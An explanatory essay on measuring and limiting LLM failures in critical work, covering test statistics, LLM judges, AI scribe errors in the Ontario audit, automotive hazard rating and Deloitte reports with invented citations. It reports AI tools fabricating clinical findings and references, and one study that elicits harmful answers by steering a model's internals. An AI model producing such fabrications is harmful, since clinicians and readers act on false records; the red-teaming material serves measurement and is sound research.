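How closely a test must match real use depends on the model. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave several models two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 90.9% right on one set and 55.2% on the other. A user who asked nine easier questions for every harder one would therefore get about 87% right answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the mix would hardly matter.

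A test set can also lack some kinds of request. If 5% of a health chatbot's users write in a language that the testers left out, and 10% of the answers those users get are seriously wrong, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 200, even if the chatbot passes every test. Differences in wording or layout between the tests and real requests can also hide failures, on a smaller scale.

Many tests of LLMs are not independent either. If a chatbot misunderstands the first message in a conversation, its next nine answers may be wrong for the same reason. In that case, 3,000 answers from 300 conversations are closer to 300 tests, and a run with no failures rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Asking 100 questions 30 times each also produces 3,000 answers, but it tests only 100 different questions. Separate conversations can also share a fault, for example when the system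 fetches the same outdated document for all of them. Zhao proposes treating each conversation as a single test, clearing the system's memory in between, and recording what different tests have in common.

The third assumption fails whenever the supplier updates the product. A service includes a model, hidden instructions, filters, a store of documents, and often a router that assigns each request to a model, and a change to any of them can alter the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so confidence in a fix has to come from running the software for a long time afterwards. A practice that collects 30,000 checked cases over two years, while the supplier updates the product every few months, will never have 30,000 tests of any one version.

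### When the judge makes mistakes

Because expert time is expensive, many researchers have another LLM judge the answers. This works reasonably well when failures are common, but if they are rare, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

Take 3,000 answers of which 3 are real failures, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers. It raises about 30 false alarms. If it also catches all three real failures, it flags 33 answers, for an apparent failure rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general formula:

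judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers the judge flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures it flags.

Testers can solve this for the true rate if they know the judge's error rates exactly. But if the judge flags 1.1% of good answers instead of 1%, the same 33 flags imply no failures, and if it flags 0.9%, they imply about six. To tell these cases apart, people have to check a great many answers themselves.

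Feng and colleagues designed a test that accounts for this uncertainty. People check a small set of answers to estimate the judge's error rates, the judge marks a much larger set, and the system passes only if the share of flagged answers is low enough to allow for errors in both steps. In their main illustration, which tolerates a failure rate of 25%, a good enough judge saves human work, but it does not when the tolerated rate is 1 in 1,000. In the best possible case, the system never fails, and the judge catches every failure, flags 1% of good answers and can mark unlimited cases. Even then, by their formula, people would have to check about 27,000 good answers to give the system an even chance of passing. Without the judge, checking 3,000 would be enough.

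People could instead check only the 33 answers that the judge flagged. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 3,000 answers without a confirmed failure rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, but not 1 in 1,000. The judge may also miss the errors that matter, since an LLM that shares a misconception with the model under test will mark the wrong answer as right.

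*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of publishing raw judge scores without a margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers also publish the judge's error rates and the number of cases those rates are based on.

Human judges also make mistakes, and this problem is older than LLMs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about twenty years. They noted that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, so doubts about whether the testing equipment and the oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct) could be trusted had become more important.

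### Getting more out of fewer tests

Researchers can learn more from each test in several ways. One is *importance sampling*, in which testers deliberately produce more failures than would normally occur, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives rare bad answers by sampling from an altered version of it. They add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which makes bad answers more likely. They then weight each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be bad, and each counts as one thousandth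 of a failure. The estimate is therefore 0.05 failures in 500 answers, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no failure in 500 tries.

In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get about the same results. Most of the experiments used 313 requests that a model should refuse, but a smaller one used leading questions that encourage made-up answers. The study also shows that trying each request only once can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the 313 requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

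The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which buyers of commercial products don't have. Angell and colleagues tried it only on fairly small models and single questions, and used an LLM to judge the outputs. The method also estimates the failure rate for only one request at a time. Harmless rewordings of a request changed that rate by several orders of magnitude, so testers still need a good sample of what real users write.

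Testers without access to the model can apply the same idea to the requests. If they suspect that handwritten letters cause most of the errors, they can make half of their tests handwritten and then weight the results by the true share of handwritten letters. This gives a better estimate of the failures they suspected, but not of the others. If handwritten letters are 2% of the post and 3,000 tests are split evenly, only 1,500 tests cover the other 98%. If no test fails, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 1 in 500, which is worse than a plain random sample of 3,000 would have given.

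Bayesian methods combine test results with prior knowledge. Someone who can justify treating past experience as equivalent to 1,000 clean tests needs only another 2,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But such an assumption is hard to justify. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test begins. Without prior knowledge, the Bayesian limit is almost the same as 3/n.

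HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, is a careful version of this approach. The user enters a range of starting beliefs instead of a single one and gets a range of results, which shows how much the conclusion depends on those beliefs. The method groups related tasks, so that results on one kind of programming task also affect the estimate for another, and it weights each kind by its share of the operational profile. It can also calculate the chance of completing many tasks in a row without a failure.

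HIP-LLM makes uncertainty more visible but does not remove the need for tests. In one simulation, the true reliability was 58.6% and its central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, about as close as those of simpler Bayesian methods. In the experiments with real models, the estimated success rates were roughly 80 to 87%, far below the rates that matter for critical tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also used benchmarks in place of a real operational profile and assumed that every task starts in a fresh session.

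It may also be possible to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, then focus on the riskiest requests. The more requests there are, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. The researchers found that if p is the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest of n requests, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to the much larger number of requests expected in use.

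With 900 test requests, 86% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts about misuse at 90,000 requests came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and a developer who gets an alarming forecast can act before anyone is harmed. But a factor of ten is the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so such a forecast is weak evidence that a system is safe. The researchers also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, so forecasting doesn't help when the test set is unrepresentative.

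### How rare is rare enough

The best reply to the argument from aviation is that most critical tasks can tolerate far more than one failure per billion hours. At the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper, designers under British nuclear industry guidelines were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate protective systems. Littlewood and Strigini later complained that people wrongly cited them as having set a fixed limit, of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, on the failure rate that testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

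Butler and Finelli also described an exception that fits many uses of LLMs. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so the permitted failure rate per input is tiny. If a system receives only one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the same standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten hours. A doctors' practice may get a few hundred letters a week, and a computer can summarise thousands in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program. With LLMs, checking usually takes up most of the testing time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, concludes that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in every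 case.

The required failure rate also depends on how often the alternative fails. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons are known to make mistakes. If doctors who skim hospital letters overlook something important in 1 letter out of 200, software with a proven rate below 1 in 1,000 would be a clear improvement, and 3,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show it. But few practices know their own error rate, and measuring it would take the same kind of checking.

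Larger services need lower failure rates to keep the total harm the same. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one failure a year in a practice that handles 10,000 letters a year, but 100 failures a day in a chatbot that handles a million health conversations a day. Whether either number is tolerable depends on how bad the failures are and how many of them somebody catches.

### A reliability claim with an expiry date

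Testing can therefore support useful claims, but only narrow ones. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

Zhao illustrates such a claim with a service that answers customers' billing questions. The buyer will accept it only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the buyer should not accept the service yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the tests provide too little evidence to show it. If the tests were independent, about 13 failures in 720 conversations would give these figures. At the same failure rate, testing about 1,600 conversations would bring the upper limit just below 2.5%.

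A claim for software that summarises hospital letters could follow the same pattern. The service and all the numbers below are invented.

| Part of the claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Users | Doctors and office staff at 40 practices in one region |
| Service | Version 4.2, with a fixed model, instructions, document reader and filters |
| Conditions | Typed hospital letters in English of up to five pages; staff read all other letters themselves |
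| One test | One letter in a fresh session, with no more than one letter per patient |
| Failure | The summary adds, changes or omits a diagnosis, medicine, dose, allergy or requested follow-up in a way that could affect care |
| Oracle | Two clinicians compare each summary with its letter, and a third settles disagreements; in a trial with planted errors they caught at least 90% |
| Evidence | 6,000 letters chosen at random from three months of incoming post, with 2 failures |
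| Bound | Fewer than 1 failure in 800 letters, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the supplier changes any part of the service or the incoming letters change noticeably |

Two failures in n tests give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 6.3/n, or 1 in 950 for 6,000 letters. If the clinicians catch only 90% of failures, the limit rises to about 1 in 860, which is rounded to 1 in 800 in the claim for safety. A practice with 10,000 such letters a year should be prepared for up to about 12 failures a year in the unchecked summaries, and can then decide whether its own checks would catch enough of them.

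At five minutes per letter, the two clinicians would need 1,000 hours between them. Smaller random checks during the year could show whether the failure rate is rising. But if the supplier replaces the model in the fourth month, the claim no longer applies. The 6,000 results from the earlier, similar product may justify a shorter round of new tests, but until those are complete, the practices have no proven failure rate for the software they are using.

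## How an early error passes through a pipeline

If a doctors' practice has no proven failure rate for its software, it has to assume that some of the software's mistakes will get into patients' records. The harm these mistakes do depends on how later steps use them. In a pipeline, each step takes the previous step's output as its input, and most steps can't distinguish a correct input from a plausible wrong one.

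### From the consultation to a later decision

An AI scribe turns a recording of the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. The doctor signs the note, and the record system stores it. Months later, a pharmacist or a specialist who was not in the room makes a decision based on the note.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a system at Stanford Health Care that split each AI-drafted note into four sections (history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan) and filled them into the patient's record within minutes of the end of the recording. A separate section documented that the doctor had reviewed the text. This setup saves a lot of copying, but it also puts any wrong sentence in the draft under the right heading, where it looks just like a sentence the doctor typed.

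Some errors change only one word of a sentence. A physician interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* complained that the AI scribe DAX Copilot often wrote that patients did something when they had said "I did not". Another physician had caught it listing people who were not in the room.

Record systems can require that a dose is a number and that a drug is on the list of known drugs, and better ones warn about excessive doses or dangerous combinations. These checks compare an entry with general rules, not with what was said during the appointment. Suppose a doctor prescribes 50 milligrams of sertraline, an antidepressant, but the LLM's note lists 50 milligrams of sumatriptan, a migraine drug. The entry passes because sumatriptan is a known drug and 50 milligrams is a normal dose. A typing error such as "sertralxne"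 would fail, but LLMs seldom make that kind of error because a probable word is usually also a valid entry.

Omissions are even harder to check for, because there is no entry to examine. Software can reject a blank allergy field, but if the patient mentioned two allergies and the note lists only one, the list looks complete. Only someone who remembers the consultation, has the recording or finds the second allergy in another document can notice the gap.

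Errors get harder to check against the source with every step. A specialist reading a referral letter doesn't normally have the recording of the consultation, and the practice may have deleted it. Each new document is also shorter than the one before, so "the patient thinks her mother may have had diabetes" can become "family history of diabetes" and finally a ticked box. Once the same error is in a note, a letter and a hospital summary, the three documents seem to confirm it, although they all repeat one incorrect sentence. A correction has to reach every copy, and sometimes nobody can trace where the error began, as with the letter about psychedelic mushrooms.

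### Two illustrations

The numbers in these two illustrations are invented.

A pipeline has five steps: speech to text, text to note, note to referral letter, letter to hospital summary, and summary to treatment plan. Each step is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and no step repairs an earlier one, the chance that all five are right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

About one case in ten therefore has an error somewhere, though each of the five suppliers can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. This figure changes little if the errors are not independent, unless they strongly overlap. It is exactly 10% if no two errors affect the same case, and drops to 2% only if all the errors fall on the same cases. If the specialist who writes the treatment plan notices and corrects half of the earlier errors, about 6% of cases go wrong instead of 10%.

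For the other illustration, take a scribe service that writes 100,000 notes a day. Serious errors occur in 1% of them, and the doctors who review the notes catch 80% of those errors. That leaves

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 200

serious errors a day in patients' records, or 73,000 a year. Many will do no harm, because nobody ever acts on them. If the supplier halves the error rate, 100 a day remain, provided that doctors still catch 80%. If they have come to trust the software and catch only 60%, there are 200 again.

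The volume in this example is plausible. Canada's national scribe programme pays for licences for up to 10,000 clinicians and covers about 1.2 million consultations a month, or roughly 40,000 a day, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

### The Ontario audit

The most detailed public record of scribe errors comes from Ontario, Canada. A provincial agency, Supply Ontario, drew up a list of approved scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the agency chose them.

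Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of error.

| Error in the notes | Approved scribes that made it |
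|---|---|
| Fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missing some or all of the mental-health issues across both tests | 6 of 20 |

One fabricated statement was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A later doctor would think that someone had examined the patient for lumps and found none, and might not repeat the examination. An invented negative finding is therefore worse than a blank, which would at least leave the question open.

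These counts do not give an error rate per note. Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated something in at least one of their two notes. If fabrication was equally likely in every note and independent between notes, a rate of about one note in four would produce that result. The wrong drugs are harder to interpret because all the scribes were given the same recordings, so a single unclear drug name could account for many of the 12.

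The test was also easier than real use because Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations. A bidder could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. Bidders had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General points out that nobody watched them produce the notes. Because an LLM's output varies from run to run, even an unedited note could be better than what a doctor would typically get if the bidder chose it from several.

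The errors had little effect on which scribes won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The approved scribes scored 12 out of 20 for accuracy on average. Bidders needed 371 points in total but no minimum for any one criterion, so a scribe could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed.

That left the doctor's review as the main protection. OntarioMD told doctors to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation, giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and holding live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed to introduce minimum scores, to study whether a mandatory confirmation was feasible and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying the mandatory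 and technical criteria together already gave it enough. But in the mandatory stage, bidders had only declared that their software met the requirements.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors arose while the province was testing the scribes, not during patient care. He said that doctors always review the notes before making a decision, and that those who use scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, answered that scribes were in use and that her own doctor had used one during a recent visit, CJME reported.

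The minister is right that the notes came from simulated consultations, and the audit does not show that any patient was harmed. But such tests are meant to predict how a product will behave with patients, and all 20 products went on the approved list despite their errors. A better objection is that the results are old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant on health care and AI, said that the audit concerned scribes from 2024, that newer ones were better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He also thought that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. The audit is therefore good evidence of how a government bought scribes, but weak evidence of how often today's products make errors.

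### Scribes in ordinary practice

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a scribe, provide better evidence on benefits. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided 238 physicians from 14 specialties into three groups. One used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one used a scribe called Nabla, and one wrote notes as usual. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, reports that the scribes reduced physicians' scores by 39.9 and 31.7 points on a workload scale from 0 to 400. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* cautions that the trial was short and took place at a single academic centre.

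A second trial, by Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin, also found that scribes reduced exhaustion, though they did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribes also cut the time spent on notes.

The time scribes save in general is less clear. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who used scribes with several thousand who did not, at five academic health systems. The users spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift. That adds up to 80 minutes over five shifts, far less than the five to seven hours in the minister's reply. OntarioMD had earlier reported that scribes cut time on paperwork by 70 to 90%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario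 doctors hallucinate*. The comparison of clinicians was not randomised, and savings varied with use. Clinicians who used a scribe for more than half of their visits saved about twice as much time in the record system.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies were mostly of low quality and their results often disagreed. The review that covers both randomised trials found the effect on documentation time so uncertain that there may be no saving at all. It also concluded that a new clinic might see no change in burnout.

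Doctors nevertheless like scribes. In an independent evaluation of Canada's national programme, about 90% of clinicians rated them as valuable, and about 80% said they felt more engaged with their patients. A saving of 16 minutes would not explain that. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* similarly reports that the time saved in the five-system comparison was unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. Doctors may be relieved to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. That relief may also make care safer, because doctors with burnout report more medical errors, although this correlation does not show that a scribe would prevent any.

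There is less evidence on errors in practice. According to Consultant360, average scores for different aspects of note quality in the Wisconsin trial ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, and the software's performance did not drift. These scores are good, but a high average is possible even when a few notes are dangerous.

Asking doctors about particular errors comes closer to what a buyer needs. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. They checked 356 of them for omissions, wrong inclusions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. The design is sensible, but even if the 356 notes were a random sample with no serious errors, they would only rule out rates of serious error above about 1 in 120.

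EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes an April 2026 study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers wrote notes on the same five recorded cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that thoroughness was among the scribes' weakest points, which fits the many omissions in Ontario. However, people who write notes for a study may take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary practice.

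### A wrong rating in a safety analysis

Engineering has pipelines of the same kind. When carmakers develop a system, their engineers work out what could go wrong. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by how badly people could be hurt (severity, S), how often the driving situation occurs (exposure, E) and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability, C). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest result, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough, while levels A to D call for increasingly strict safety measures. Everyone who later designs or tests the system works from that level.

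Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested how well LLMs do this work. They collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all about vehicles that produce drive force when they should not. The cases differed in road, weather, speeds, distances and people nearby. Certified safety engineers had analysed every case. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then analysed 1,000 of the cases with three solved examples to guide them.

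The models' descriptions of the hazards sounded plausible but could still miss most of what the engineers considered important. Another LLM compared them with the engineers' descriptions and scored them from 0 to 1. Most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction and the situation together led to the accident was only 0.2.

The risk ratings were poor. Wu and colleagues measured them with *macro-F1*, which prevents a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common level. For each level, precision is the share of the model's choices of that level that are correct, and recall is the share of the hazards at that level that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

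F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose 70 out of 100 hazards are QM, 15 are A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A program that always answers "QM" is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and 0 for each of the other levels, so its macro-F1 is about 0.21.

GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the safety level, 0.261, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. A short list of fixed rules, such as "highest severity if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved", scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

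Macro-F1 penalizes a near miss, such as B instead of A, as much as a dangerous error. More worryingly, across the nine models, 14.9% of the hazards that needed a safety level received a QM rating instead. That rate rose to 41.0% when the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

A single wrong rating can change the final result. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 kilometres per hour while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the hazard E4, S3 and C1, which gives level B. The model agreed on exposure and severity but chose C3, meaning that the people involved could hardly avoid the harm, and this raised the result to level D. Every rating was an allowed value and the table was applied correctly, so a format check would find nothing wrong. This mistake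 would probably cost the carmaker money without hurting anyone. But if the result were wrongly QM, which calls for no special safety requirements, those requirements would never be written, and engineers working on later steps would have no reason to notice that they were missing.

In another case, the engineers described a car that speeds up on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario that Wu and colleagues print includes the distance but not the slope, so the missing slope may not be entirely the model's error. The distance helps to determine whether the driver has time to brake, and anyone who rated controllability from the model's description alone would not have it.

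*SAFARI* covers one kind of malfunction, and newer models may do better. The models it tested had little guidance beyond three examples, whereas engineers have training and can debate with colleagues. Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own.

### Invented references in a government report

Errors can also enter a pipeline near its end, after the experts have finished the difficult work. In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, under a contract with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations worth about A$440,000. The published report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

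Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that, after completing the review, its team used two AI tools, ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist, for what it called publishing tasks. The team gave the tools a prepared summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. It also gave them the list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. Both tasks could introduce errors, though they sound harmless. The new text about the court case was a summary of a summary, and a model asked to "complete" a citation may fill any gap with something probable.

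The false citations were correctly formatted. One named a real professor of public law, Lisa Burton Crawford, and gave a book title, a publisher and a year. Another gave a journal's volume, issue and page number. Software that checked only the format would have accepted both. To find the errors, someone had to search for the works or already know that they did not exist. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the Crawford title because he had never heard of the book and it was outside her field.

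Deloitte's accounts of its checks are hard to reconcile. In its September letter, the firm said that staff had reviewed the tools' output, corrected some errors and missed others. In an October apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The false citations reached the client even though the firm had trained its staff to compare all AI output with the sources.

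CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. The firm also issued a corrected report that disclosed the use of AI, and insisted that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since the AI tools that caused these errors were used only after the review was complete. However, readers need the references to check the findings, and some of the references did not lead to a source. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) was replaced again in February 2026 with further corrections.

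Similar errors turned up a year later in a Deloitte report for Western Australia on merging three universities. The state paid A$166,000 for the report and is now seeking a refund (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Besides invented references, the report contained wrong sums, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. It is not clear whether AI caused the wrong sums. The government has been told that the errors do not change the findings. A simple check of the addition could have caught the wrong total before publication, but journalists found it afterwards. The first public warning about the references came from a Reddit post.

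## Why expert review catches only part of the errors

Like Ontario and Deloitte, most organisations that use LLMs for critical tasks rely on a qualified person to read the output before anyone acts on it. But a reviewer who trusts the software, is short of time or cannot see the source will miss errors, and may also reject correct content.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributed it to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to a machine that is usually right.

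Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

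Physicians offered unchanged ChatGPT recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the drop in scores for those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group may never have seen the errors.

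In the trial, doctors who knew about the problem and were free to ignore the advice still did worse when the advice was wrong. The trial was small, the cases were fictitious, and no group worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

An experiment with radiologists found a larger effect, though with a simulated image-reading system instead of an LLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

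Other studies have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer only 67 times, but 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of another image-reading model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting the wrong prediction caused harm in 12 cases, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the model could have misled anyone.

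Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The notes of doctors who had its help were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although a few copied errors would not show up in this comparison.

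The size of the bias evidently depends heavily on the task and the tool, so a hospital can't use the figure from any of these studies to tell how many errors its own doctors catch.

### Rare errors and expensive checks

The Pakistani trial included flawed recommendations in half of its cases, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Reviewers of a good product see errors much less often. If a doctor signs 20 scribe notes a day and 1 in 100 contains a serious error, the doctor will come across one about once a week. If the supplier reduces the rate to 1 in 1,000, that becomes about once every ten weeks. Few people can keep reading closely when they find nothing in nearly every check.

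Better software still lets fewer errors through, even if review becomes less thorough. At a serious error rate of 1 in 100 notes, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors misses 2 per 1,000 notes. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only one gets through even if the reviewer stops reading. But the practice would then rely on the software alone while believing that a reviewer was also checking the notes.

Checking a note properly also takes a long time. To compare it with a 15-minute consultation, the doctor would have to replay up to 15 minutes of audio, or up to five hours for 20 patients. Scribe users in the comparison at five American health systems saved about 16 minutes per shift, so replaying one or two recordings would use up that saving. In practice, doctors compare the note with their memory, which works well straight after the appointment but less well at the end of the day, when they have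 seen 19 other people.

A reviewer can find false statements by reading the note line by line, but to find omissions, the reviewer has to check whether each important point from the consultation is in the note.

When an LLM gives advice, even a complete recording wouldn't help if the missing item is a test that nobody mentioned, because the reviewer has to think of it unprompted. A general practitioner who asks an LLM about a rare kidney disease usually does so because they don't know which tests a kidney specialist would order.

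### How often the advice could do harm

The most detailed study of such advice is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which was substantially extended in mid-2026. Its benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), starts from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist answers from the records without seeing the patient.

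The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten variations of each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants made 1,100 tasks.

To decide what counted as an error, the group had eight LLMs suggest good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. A physician merged duplicates, which reduced the list from 17,278 actions to 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant that recommending it was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

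One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue. Two models gave conflicting answers that both read like competent medical advice. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion.

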